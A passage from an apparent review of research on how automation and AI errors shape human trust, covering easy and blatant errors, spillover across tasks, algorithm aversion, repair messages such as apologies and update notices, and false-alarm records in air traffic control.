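To separate timing from novelty, researchers would need at least three groups. One would see an error on trial 5, another on trial 50, and a third on both. Comparing the first two groups would show how much an unbroken record before the error matters. Comparing the second and third would show whether an error on trial 50 does more harm as a first failure than as a second. Single-error experiments have only the first two groups, and experiments that put all the errors in one half of the session add the problem of long runs.

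The house-hunting experiment comes closest to having the third group. In its last session, some people saw the system fail for the first time after two good sessions, while others saw it fail for the second time after one bad session and one good one. Trust fell significantly in both groups. About three-quarters of the first group and just under two-thirds of the second still asked for suggestions, and few in either group submitted the wrong house once they had seen it (about 11% and 6%). There is no sign here that a first failure was especially damaging, but the groups were small and people could easily check the suggestions.

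No one in these experiments used the system for long. Freel and colleagues' survey took about 14 minutes and the insect task about 20, and even the house hunters used their system on only three days. An error that came late in one of these experiments would still be early for an airport screener, possibly within her first shift.

After a long period of use, an error can also be a sign that the system has changed. In most experiments with a single error, the system is equally good throughout and the error is due to chance, so someone who trusts it much less at the end has overreacted. Real screening software gets updates and has to handle new kinds of bags. If it begins to fail after six months of good work, the screener may be right to give the recent failures more weight than the old successes.

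## Experiments on easy, blatant and unrelated errors

Two misses by the baggage software can affect the screener's trust differently. She may wonder whether the software works at all if it misses a kitchen knife lying flat in a half-empty bag, but if it misses a ceramic blade wedged behind a laptop, she may think most people would have missed it too. Researchers have studied such differences by varying how easy the failed task was and how obvious the mistake was. They have also tested whether an error on one task makes people less willing to use the same system for another.

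### Failures on easy tasks

Hoff and Bashir's claim that failures on easy-looking tasks may damage trust more comes from two experiments that Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published in 2006. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In the second, one version of the aid erred only on difficult trials and another on both easy and difficult ones. The researchers also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

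In both experiments, participants who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. They also needed less evidence before reporting a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The first experiment is more striking because the aid that missed only easy targets caught the difficult ones, where people most need help. Even so, its users disagreed with it on difficult trials more than other participants disagreed with an aid that missed difficult targets.

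Their reasoning may have been that a machine which fails at something easy can't be trusted with something hard. This is often a good inference. Suppose a user thinks a machine is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and a poor one is right on 80% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. Before she sees any results, she expects the machine to be right on 65% of hard cases. A failure on a hard case lowers that estimate to 59%, since even good machines often fail on those. A failure on an easy case lowers it more, to 51%, because a good machine would almost never fail there.

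The calculation assumes that machines and people find the same cases hard. This was false of the aid that missed only easy targets, but it is true of most human colleagues, so participants had some reason to expect it of the aid. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators about an aid's specific limits so that they can compare its accuracy with their own on each kind of case.

A simpler explanation is that people notice easy errors more. A participant knows at once when the aid misses a target in plain sight, but she may never learn that it missed a well-hidden one. Participants whose aid failed on easy trials may therefore have noticed more of its errors, even if they drew no conclusion from how easy the trials were.

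### Easy errors by generative AI

Newer AI systems often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern known as the jagged frontier. For example, language models that can handle dozens of languages have miscounted the letters in common words. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern discourages people from using AI. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 American adults.

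Participants watched an AI tool try to make ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or a similar complication. Participants earned $0.10 each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed, and afterwards they saw a summary of its results. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex.

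Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. Each success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid about $0.25.

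The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so more errors reduced use. But participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid almost as much as those who saw errors on hard ones ($0.23 compared with $0.25, p = 0.16).

Even the number of errors had a small effect. Someone who based her bid only on the failure rate she had seen would have offered $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The user with the Beta(8,2) belief, who gives equal weight to her expectations and the ten results, would have lowered her bid by 10 cents. Participants lowered theirs by 6 cents. They may have worried more about their own ability to write good instructions, which they could learn little about from the tool's record.

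The result on easy errors is also uncertain. The estimated difference was about a cent, with a standard error of about a cent, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 3 cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Shifting the same number of errors to easy tasks could therefore lower bids as much as adding two errors, and this experiment might not have detected it.

The average bid may also not reflect what people learned. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams had good reason to bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave her average unchanged. Madhavan and colleagues measured more specifically whether easy errors made people reject the aid's advice on difficult trials.

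Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept a strange pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. For example, a calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but nobody finds that confusing. In their experiment, the diagrams were ordered from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. The researchers expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce use more.

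Easy errors did affect participants' opinions of AI. On questions such as whether AI makes them more productive, scores changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks. The effect on opinions therefore looks more dependable than the effect on use.

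Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, however, those who saw five easy errors did bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they corrected for the many comparisons they made. If the result holds, people who know that AI has uneven abilities may no longer take an easy error as a sign of general incompetence. The 2006 participants had less reason to expect uneven abilities.

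### Obvious mistakes

A mistake can be obvious even when the task is hard. If a model predicts that a student will score 104 out of 100 in an exam and she scores 70, anyone could have seen beforehand that the prediction was wrong. If it predicts 70 and she scores 36, the error is just as large, but the prediction looked reasonable until the results came out. Obviousness is also different from the severity that Freel and colleagues varied, because a mistake of any severity can be obvious or hidden.

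In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman reported four experiments on blatant mistakes, which they define as mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Two of the experiments compared blatant mistakes with ones that were equally wrong but harder to spot. One used a predictive model that estimated quantities, and the other used a large language model that answered reasoning problems. In both, blatant mistakes made people less willing to use the system than subtler ones did.

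The two teams varied different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the diagram experiment. Anthis and colleagues told everyone how the tool had performed, so a failure on a complex diagram was as visible as a failure on a simple one. Müller-Trede and colleagues kept the size of the mistake the same and varied how easily people could see it. Together, the results suggest that easy errors did so much damage in 2006 partly because participants could recognise them without help. This explanation is tentative because the tasks were very different and a bid of a few cents differs from a choice between using a system and rejecting it.

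In another of the four experiments, participants avoided an algorithm after it made blatant mistakes, but less so when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise. This is surprising because in the insect experiment, experts reacted strongly to the AI's errors and novices barely did. Perhaps expertise helps people recognise both errors and good answers. Novices may be able to identify only the worst answers, and so judge the algorithm mostly by those. The AI in the insect experiment was wrong about half the time, so experts had less reason to be impressed.

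If people lose trust mainly over mistakes they notice, they may lose the most trust in systems whose errors are least dangerous to them. A reader who notices that a chatbot has dated the French Revolution to 1989 will not repeat the error, but she might well repeat 1788. A developer who removed only the obvious mistakes would make the system slightly more accurate but much more trusted. Users would then check its answers less, even though they would be unlikely to catch the remaining mistakes without checking.

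### Errors that spread to other tasks

A single AI system now often does many jobs, so a user can see it fail at one before deciding whether to use it for another. If she already knows that it does the second job well, the failure should not affect her decision. Economists call this principle choice independence, which means that a preference between two options for one task should not depend on how they perform at an unrelated task.

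Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 611 people who played farmers. Participants predicted how much water two invented crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, the researchers told them to ignore temperature and concentrate on wind. For the difficult crop, all three mattered, and participants had to work out for themselves how.

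Participants first studied 20 past rounds, which showed the AI's predictions and errors for both crops. They then made ten practice predictions with feedback, followed by ten paid rounds without it. In each paid round, they decided separately for each crop whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it did so for one crop and was systematically wrong about the other.

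The table shows how often participants used the AI for a crop on which it performed as well as possible. The crops' water needs varied slightly at random in every round for some participants, and rarely but by large amounts for others.

| Crop | Random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
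| Difficult | Small, every round | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Difficult | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the difficult crop reduced use of the AI for the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both settings. When the AI was bad at the difficult crop, participants' own predictions for the easy crop were off by 8 to 9 units on average, compared with about 3 for the AI. Participants lost one coin from a possible 35 for each unit of error, so refusing the AI's help cost them around 6 coins.

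The loss is hard to justify, because participants had already seen the AI predict the easy crop well in 30 rounds. Its failures on the difficult crop should have added almost nothing to what they knew about its accuracy on the easy one. In the setting with rare, large variations, participants' estimates of that accuracy did not change significantly. They used the AI less even though they seem to have known it was good at predicting the easy crop.

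In one comparison, however, participants used the AI more for the difficult crop when it was bad at the easy one, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. These participants rated the AI as less trustworthy overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the difficult crop. This might be a contrast effect, in which good predictions look better beside bad ones. The effect appeared in only one of the two settings, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

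The tasks were unrelated in that each crop followed its own formula, but both involved predicting irrigation, so some participants may have formed a single opinion of the AI's skill at it. The flawed AI was also very inaccurate, with predictions for the difficult crop that were off by about 17 units, compared with 13 or 14 for the participants themselves. The effect of an occasional mistake might not spread between tasks in the same way.

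The carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found is easier to justify, because their participants had not yet seen the AI attempt the new task. The participants also adjusted somewhat for the change of task. They raised their estimates from the end of the previous task by 7 to 9 points more when the next task was travel planning or images than when it was grammar.

Some of the carry-over may come from differences between people, because an optimist will give high ratings in every task. However, Biswas and colleagues also found that the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting estimate in the next, when the analysis left out people's own closing estimates. They had randomised the order of the tasks, so this is better evidence that errors themselves carry over. Participants who expected the AI to be accurate were also more likely to let it answer for them, so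 a chatbot that makes grammar mistakes might put users off trying its travel advice.

### Errors that spread to other systems

People may also trust one system less because of another's errors. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated. Richardson and colleagues call this the "one bad apple" effect and attribute it to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, but people did not generalise as strongly from one human to others.

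Pilots and control-room operators often work with several alarms at once, so errors in one may affect their trust in the others. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) describes this contagion in a simulated aviation task, including the effects of both false alarms and misses on compliance and reliance. According to system-wide trust theory, an operator forms one opinion of all her aids, so repeated false alarms from the fuel warning would also make her slower to respond to the hydraulic warning. If she judged each aid by its own record, her response to the hydraulic warning would not change.

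The right approach depends on how the aids work. A fault in one warning should make the operator suspicious of both if they share a sensor or a processor, because it is then evidence about the other, but not if they share only a panel. Operators often can't tell what the warnings share, and many users of AI products don't know whether two assistants run on the same model.

### Whether people judge machines more harshly than people

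In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published five studies that made algorithm aversion a major research topic. Participants predicted outcomes such as the success of MBA students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. Some first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, some both and some neither. They then chose whose forecasts to use. People who had seen the algorithm err became much less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even though it had outperformed the human, according to a summary of the results in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025).

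Tariq and colleagues then compared reactions to identical errors by a person and an algorithm. In the first of their two studies, 594 Americans read about a college that tested its admissions process on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm tried to identify those 30 and missed 16. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about the method's continued use. The average was 4.96 for the algorithm and 4.42 for the officer.

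The researchers suspected that people are harsher on whichever option is unfamiliar. They told some participants that colleges had conventionally used human officers, and told others that the convention was algorithms. They described the conventional method as ten years old, widespread and essential to the system. When human officers were the convention, participants rated the algorithm 5.01 and the officer 4.23, with higher ratings being harsher. When algorithms were the convention, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap fell from 0.78 to 0.31. Most of that change came from harsher judgements of the officer.

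Harsher ratings for the algorithm don't necessarily show bias. A state that adopts one algorithm may repeat its mistakes at every college, while an officer's mistakes affect the applications she reads. The participants were also judging a story and had nothing to gain from choosing the better forecaster. When Müller-Trede and colleagues showed people a blatant mistake by either an algorithm or another person, people avoided the person much as they avoided the algorithm. Their direct replication of an influential study also suggested that blatant mistakes contribute to algorithm aversion. Some apparent aversion to algorithms could therefore be a reaction to obvious mistakes by anyone.

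Another reply to Dietvorst and colleagues is that people are sensibly comparing the AI with the human forecaster. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), participants chose between the two after learning how large a previous error had been. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. A later account, also titled *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people did not abandon the AI when both forecasters had made the same error.

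Whether people kept using the AI depended on how its error compared with the error they expected from a human. Suppose a user expects an AI's forecasts to be off by 4 points and a human's by 10. If the AI is off by 7, it has disappointed her but is still the better choice, so on this account she keeps it. She switches only if its error exceeds 10. This is evidence against Dzindolet and colleagues' proposal that people reject machines for falling short of near-perfection.

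Someone who has seen only an algorithm's errors might reasonably prefer a human whose errors she hasn't seen. That preference is harder to explain as a sensible comparison when people have watched both and the algorithm has done better. One possible reason for it is that people who watch a series of forecasts have to keep track of two records and may remember only the worst mistakes, whereas a stated error is easy to compare.

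The crop experiment supports the idea that people compare the AI's ability with their own, but only when they can judge their own. When the AI was systematically wrong about the easy crop, participants who could outperform it used it only 10% to 20% of the time, while those who did worse than the AI still used it about 55% of the time. For the difficult crop, where participants had no rule to follow, people of all abilities used the flawed AI less, including those whose own predictions were worse.

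## Experiments on whether trust recovers

A machine can sometimes regain a person's trust just by working well. In Kahr and colleagues' experiment on legal cases, trust returned within a few cases after a single error, without any apology or explanation. Recovery is less certain after a long period of poor performance, or when people can't see that the machine has improved.

### Recovery after one malfunction

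Two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019 show how quickly trust can return. In one, 31 people played Tetris while riding along a motorway in a car that steered and overtook by itself. For about half, the car signalled a malfunction midway through the drive, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time the car overtook.

Average trust was 5.69 before the malfunction, 5.06 just after it and 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. In the group without a malfunction, the ratings at the same points were 5.33, 5.22 and 5.49. At the end of the motorway drive, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the other experiment, trust also dipped and recovered among people who had received no explanation of malfunctions beforehand.

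This was a mild failure, because the car gave a signal and parked itself. A passenger could learn that the car has faults but handles them safely. A failure to brake would be a harder test of whether trust recovers.

Trust also fell when nothing had gone wrong. The car twice asked people to take over because it had reached a situation it wasn't designed for. After the first request, trust dipped and then recovered. After the second, trust was still falling at the final measurement, whether or not people had experienced the malfunction. The drive ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered again.

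### When a poor aid becomes a good one

In an experiment published in 2024, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University tested what happens when an aid starts badly and then improves. Ninety-eight people played analysts judging soil samples by colour. On each of 300 trials, they saw an automated recommendation, then a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds, and chose which colour covered more of it. The split was always 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials, and never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

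The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants, in steps of 10 percentage points every 50 trials, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. The researchers had told everyone that the aid's accuracy could vary from place to place, and they announced a new place before each block of 50 trials.

Trust in the deteriorating aid rose slightly and then declined, with a delay. Trust in the improving aid declined steadily and did not recover even when the aid was perfect. Simple counting can't explain this, because the improving aid's overall record rose from 50% after the first block to 75% at the end, and someone who kept an accurate count would have begun to trust it more at some point.

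The lab's main explanation is that people quickly learned to ignore an aid that was at first no better than chance, and so never noticed that it had improved. People who stop using a machine also miss its later successes, but these participants were still shown every recommendation and would have missed the improvement because they had stopped paying attention. The researchers also consider the possibility that early distrust persisted even among people who noticed the improvement.

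The lack of feedback probably made the improvement harder to see. Suppose a participant picks the right colour 80% of the time by eye, and judges the aid by how often it agrees with her. If her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she and the aid will agree on 50% of trials when it is 50% reliable, 62% when it is 70% reliable and 80% when it is perfect. The perfect aid will seem wrong to her on the 20% of trials where she is wrong herself. This would hide some, but not all, of the improvement. The lab also found that trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability, which fits this explanation.

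The researchers then recruited 49 new participants, whose aid started at 70% reliability, rose to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people can come to trust an improving aid if it is reasonably good when they first use it. They suggest about 70% reliability at launch, but say the right figure may depend on the application.

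The better starting accuracy may not be the only reason that trust rose. The aid that started at 70% was also right 90% of the time over the whole session, compared with 75% for the aid that started at 50%, and it was perfect for 150 trials instead of 50. Oddly, people trusted the 70% aid less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid. The people who ended up distrustful therefore began with more trust and lost it gradually.

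Trust ratings also did not always match performance. People whose aid improved from 50% to 100% accurate gave more correct answers as the session went on even though their trust ratings fell, so they presumably followed its advice at least sometimes. Those who started with the 70% aid came to trust it more, but when it was perfect they still answered only 80% to 85% of questions correctly, although they could have scored 100% by copying it.

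### Where the 70% level comes from

Papers on automation often treat 70% reliability as the point below which people stop trusting an aid. One source of this figure is a pair of small experiments that simulated a factory making drinking glasses. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty. Without seeing the glass, participants decided whether to pass it or examine it. They then learned its true condition and rated their trust in the light.

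In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues gave 21 people a perfect aid for 30 trials, followed by aids that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, in random order. Trust in the 70% aid fell during its 30 trials, while trust in the 80% aid did not, so they concluded that the threshold below which trust falls is between 70% and 80% accuracy. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues tested seven aids with accuracies from 30% to 90% on 30 people. They put the threshold at 70%, with trust growing above it and declining below it.

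A different 70% figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 work on how reliable an aid must be to improve people's performance. People can trust an aid that does not improve their performance, or distrust one that does, so the agreement between the two figures does not show that either is a general law.

Another reason to expect the trust threshold to move is that trust rises when a machine does better than a person expected and falls when it does worse. With use, someone who expected 60% accuracy should come to trust an aid that is 70% accurate more, and someone who expected 90% should come to trust it less. The threshold in the glass factory may mostly reflect what students and IT professionals expected of a warning light, and the 2017 participants had also just used a perfect one.

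Accuracy is also a poor guide to usefulness. In the glass factory, an aid that was right 30% of the time was as informative as one that was right 70% of the time, because a participant could do the opposite of what it recommended. In the airport example, software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but find no weapons, while the low-threshold software is 95% accurate and finds most of them. Whether 70% accuracy is enough also depends on how well people do alone and how serious an error would be. It may be enough for suggesting which emails contain meeting requests, but it would be far too low for brakes.

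The 2019 glass factory experiment may help explain why the soil analysts never regained their trust. Participants used very bad and very good aids within 45 minutes, in random order. By the fifth trial with each aid, their average trust already followed the order of the aids' accuracy. Unlike the soil analysts, they knew that each block brought a new aid and saw the correct answer after every trial. People may be willing to revise a low opinion if they have a reason to start afresh and can see the results.

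Runs of errors make recovery harder. In the 2017 experiment, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, on a scale from each person's lowest rating to their highest. Three failures in a row lowered it by 0.58. Five successes in a row raised it by only 0.21, about as much as four did. Yu and colleagues also found that the effect of a failure shrank as people gained experience with an aid. A run of failures may therefore reduce trust less if it comes late, although trust in a real product that gets worse might fall quite differently than it did in these short sessions.

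### Apologies, promises and updates

Developers can also try to repair trust by having the system comment on its errors. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared four such messages. In the study, 150 people judged an AI's labels for shapes and another 150 judged its labels for animals. Half of the images showed familiar shapes or animals, such as circles or cats, so participants could spot a wrong label. The rest showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, and participants judged these little better than chance.

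The AI was right on 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it displayed one of the four messages or none. Each message acknowledged that participants had lost trust and said the AI hoped to regain it. In the apology, the AI also expressed regret. In the denial, it rejected responsibility, and in the promise, it said it would do better. The fourth message said that the underlying model had been updated, and a six-second pause followed to make this more believable.

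Trust had fallen by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale during the bad spell. The table shows the difference in final trust between each message and no message, adjusted for people's earlier trust. The figures for apology, promise and denial are calculated from the comparisons that Pareek and colleagues report.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
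| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice was clearly better than no message, and the promise made almost no difference. The apology was significantly better than the denial, but Pareek and colleagues report no significant advantage over no message. With 30 people per group, the apology's gain of 0.3 points could be due to chance, though the similar results for shapes and animals make a small benefit more likely. A company that compared an apology only with a denial would overestimate how much the apology helped.

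Participants' comments suggest why the messages had different effects. Some were moved by the apology, while others objected that an AI has no feelings and so cannot be sorry. Participants raised a similar objection to the promise, and one person assumed the AI had already been doing its best. People who had just watched the AI mislabel familiar shapes found the denial deceptive.

The update notice gave people a reason to think that the AI's old record no longer applied. Participants in the glass factory experiment had roughly the same reason, because they got a new aid in each block. Pareek and colleagues add that the notice implied the errors came from a faulty model or faulty data, which made the AI seem less likely to be misleading people on purpose.

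### Accepting blame or naming another cause

A system can also blame a specific outside cause, which, unlike a flat denial, explains what went wrong. Kim and Song tested this with an AI that gave investment advice. According to Pareek and colleagues' summary, apologies from a human-like agent worked better when it blamed itself, while apologies from a machine-like agent worked better when it blamed an outside cause. People may find it natural that a program fails because of bad data, but suspect a human-like adviser of making excuses.

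*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* reports an online experiment on AI agents with 37 participants. They considered agents that apologised sincerely and accepted the blame more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The sample was small, and people will not necessarily follow an agent's next answer even if they find it likeable.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare three kinds of chatbot apology: a routine one, one that explained the error and one that expressed empathy. People generally preferred the explanation, but sometimes favoured empathy when the error was a biased answer. These preferences don't show how much trust each apology restores.

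### Explanations after an error

The best evidence that explanations restore trust comes from research on financial advice. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports two experiments in which people initially favoured an algorithmic adviser over a human one, but trusted it substantially less after a single error. The experiment on repair followed 294 people over three rounds and varied whether they received an explanation after the error. According to a later conference summary, brief explanations reversed 79% to 92% of the decline, depending on whether the measure was trust, satisfaction or dependence.

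People with more financial knowledge regained more trust, perhaps because they could tell whether the explanation made sense. The experiment had only three rounds, so it can't show whether the restored trust would have lasted or survived another error.

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) reports an experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Each person received one of three aids meant to help trust recover: scores that showed the model's confidence, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exert some control. Trust fell immediately after the error and recovered equally fast in all three groups, but the experiment compared the aids only with each other, not with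 having no aid.

Every participant received one of the three strategies, so the result could mean that all of them helped or that none did. It does not contradict the finding on financial advice, where some people received no explanation. It is also weak evidence against the finding in *When Algorithms Err* that user control softens the effect of an early error, because everyone in the trivia experiment saw the error at the same point.

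Trust recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On such a curve, going from one good answer to two restores as much trust as going from eight to sixteen. The Bayesian user from the earlier example also gains less from each new success, because each is a smaller share of all she has seen, so the slowdown need not be a sign of stubbornness. If she starts from Beta(8,2) and sees an error on the third trial, she needs five correct answers to regain the level of trust she had just before the error.

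Martell and colleagues also found that trust recovered far more slowly than ratings of reliability. However, participants rated the reliability of each answer separately and their trust in the model as a whole, and a correct answer to question 4 can be perfectly reliable even if the model got question 3 wrong.

Some participants expressed lasting distrust, and Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust "irrevocably". The design doesn't support so strong a claim, because no participants saw a late error for comparison, and trust was slowly recovering over the 17 answers that followed the early error.

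### How much trust should return

A message that restores trust helps only if the machine is reliable enough to justify that trust. For example, suppose a baggage screener judges 85% of difficult bags correctly on her own. A faulty update lowers her software's accuracy on those bags from 95% to 70%, and she stops following it. If an apology persuades her to follow it again before engineers fix the fault, she will make 30 mistakes per 100 difficult bags instead of 15. After the fix, the same apology would help, because following the software would reduce her mistakes from 15 to 5.

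In the experiment on shapes and animals, the AI's accuracy rose from 20% to 80% after the message, so people were right to trust it more. Those who saw the denial trusted it too little. But the update notice raised trust above its level in the first phase, when the AI had also been 80% accurate. One participant reported, "I trusted it almost completely again after it informed me of technical improvements." The researchers had scripted every answer, so there had been no update. If they had kept the accuracy at 20%, the same notice might well have led people to accept more wrong labels for animals they didn't recognise.

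A stricter experiment would vary the update notice and the improvement in performance separately. One group would see a notice followed by better performance, and another would see a notice followed by no change. Two more groups would see no notice, and performance would improve for only one of them. Researchers could then measure how long people keep believing a false notice, which matters more for safety than how pleased they are by a true one.

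Unlike a general apology such as "I'm sorry, I will do better", a specific explanation can help the screener decide which flagged bags to doubt. If the software reports that it mistakes hair dryers for weapons when they lie next to a laptop, she can check those bags more carefully and trust it with the rest. Her overall trust might not rise, but she would rely on the software where it is more accurate.

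### Warnings before first use

Developers can also warn people about errors before they happen. The second driving-simulator experiment tested this with 47 people. About half learned before the drive that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. This group also experienced such a stop during practice. The others knew only that the car would switch to a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

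After the malfunction, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people who had not received the explanation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had. The explanation had not significantly lowered trust beforehand. This is encouraging for designers who worry that honesty about faults will discourage users, but each group had only about a dozen people. The researchers also found a significant drop in one group and not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups.

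It is less clear that the warned participants were better calibrated. Their trust did not fall noticeably when they were told that a white truck can blind the car's sensors, or when they saw it happen, although both were reasons to trust the car less. Perhaps the safe stop reassured them enough to offset this. A warning might also keep trust too high if people treat each malfunction as one they were told about and stop counting how many occur.

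The experiments with drone pilots and underwater mines suggested that what people hear in advance can change how they respond to errors. An inaccurate warning could therefore mislead people for a long time, especially in work where they seldom find out whether the machine was right.

### Training with failures

The driving experiments suggest that experiencing failures in training may not be enough on its own to protect trust. In the first experiment, everyone experienced a harmless malfunction during practice without being told the reason for it. Their trust still fell by 0.63 points when the car malfunctioned on the motorway. This drop was no smaller than the 0.47-point drop among people in the second experiment who had neither an explanation nor a practice malfunction. The benefit in the second experiment may therefore have come from the explanation, although comparisons between two small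 experiments are rough.

Training can also teach people to expect the wrong failure. In a 2016 study by Sauer and colleagues, described by Yu and colleagues in 2017, people who had trained with an aid that tended to miss faults were very inclined to follow the automation's advice when they later encountered a failure in a different system. They made many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

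A likely reason is that people who see only misses learn to doubt the system when it is silent but have no reason to doubt its alarms. If the baggage software's trainers showed new screeners only the knives it had missed, the screeners might learn to search unflagged bags more carefully and still believe every false alarm. Training would need to include both kinds of error, preferably in realistic proportions. At the airport that means roughly 100 false alarms for every miss, so a one-day course with equal numbers of each would make misses seem far more common, relative to false alarms, than they are.

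## Records from alarms and warnings in service

When Wickens and Colcombe made a conflict alert more prone to false alarms, student pilots complied with it less. The students were new to the alert, and nobody would die if they ignored it. Air traffic controllers, nurses and people who live where tornadoes are common often have years of experience with their alarms and much more to lose. Records of what they do are the best test of whether the cry-wolf effect exists outside the laboratory. These records usually measure behaviour rather than trust, and they are harder to interpret than experiments because no researcher randomly assigned the false alarms.

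### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control software gives controllers a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts were a nuisance in en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. For en route warnings that an aircraft was too low, the estimate was 91%. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so the figures can't be used to test whether false alerts make controllers respond less.

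In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues used radar tracks to work out which of 495 alerts from en route centres were true and whether an aircraft then changed course. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. The researchers expected controllers at centres with more false alerts to miss true ones or respond to them late, partly because investigators had blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions.

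In a study of en-route air traffic control, controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, and responses were no slower. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

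The number of unanswered alerts is misleading on its own. Suppose controllers at two centres respond to every true alert and ignore every false one. If 28% of alerts are false at one centre and 58% at the other, the second group will leave about twice the share unanswered, although neither group makes a mistake. The same caution applies to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which reports that most alerts at en route, approach and tower facilities received no response. Many of those alerts were very brief.

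Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They had already seen the conflict on the radar display, so they could act correctly without trusting the alert. The students in the gauge experiment could not check as easily.

When conflicts were harder to visualise from the tracks, the controllers behaved more like the students. They depended more on the system to point out these conflicts, but complied less when it did. A cry-wolf effect would be most harmful in such cases, because a controller who can't easily see the conflict has to judge the alert mainly by how accurate past alerts have been.

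The study covered about 270 true alerts across five facilities, which may be too few to detect a small increase in missed responses. The facilities may also have differed in traffic and staffing. Controllers have a professional duty to keep aircraft apart, so the records can't show how they would treat the alerts if responding were optional.

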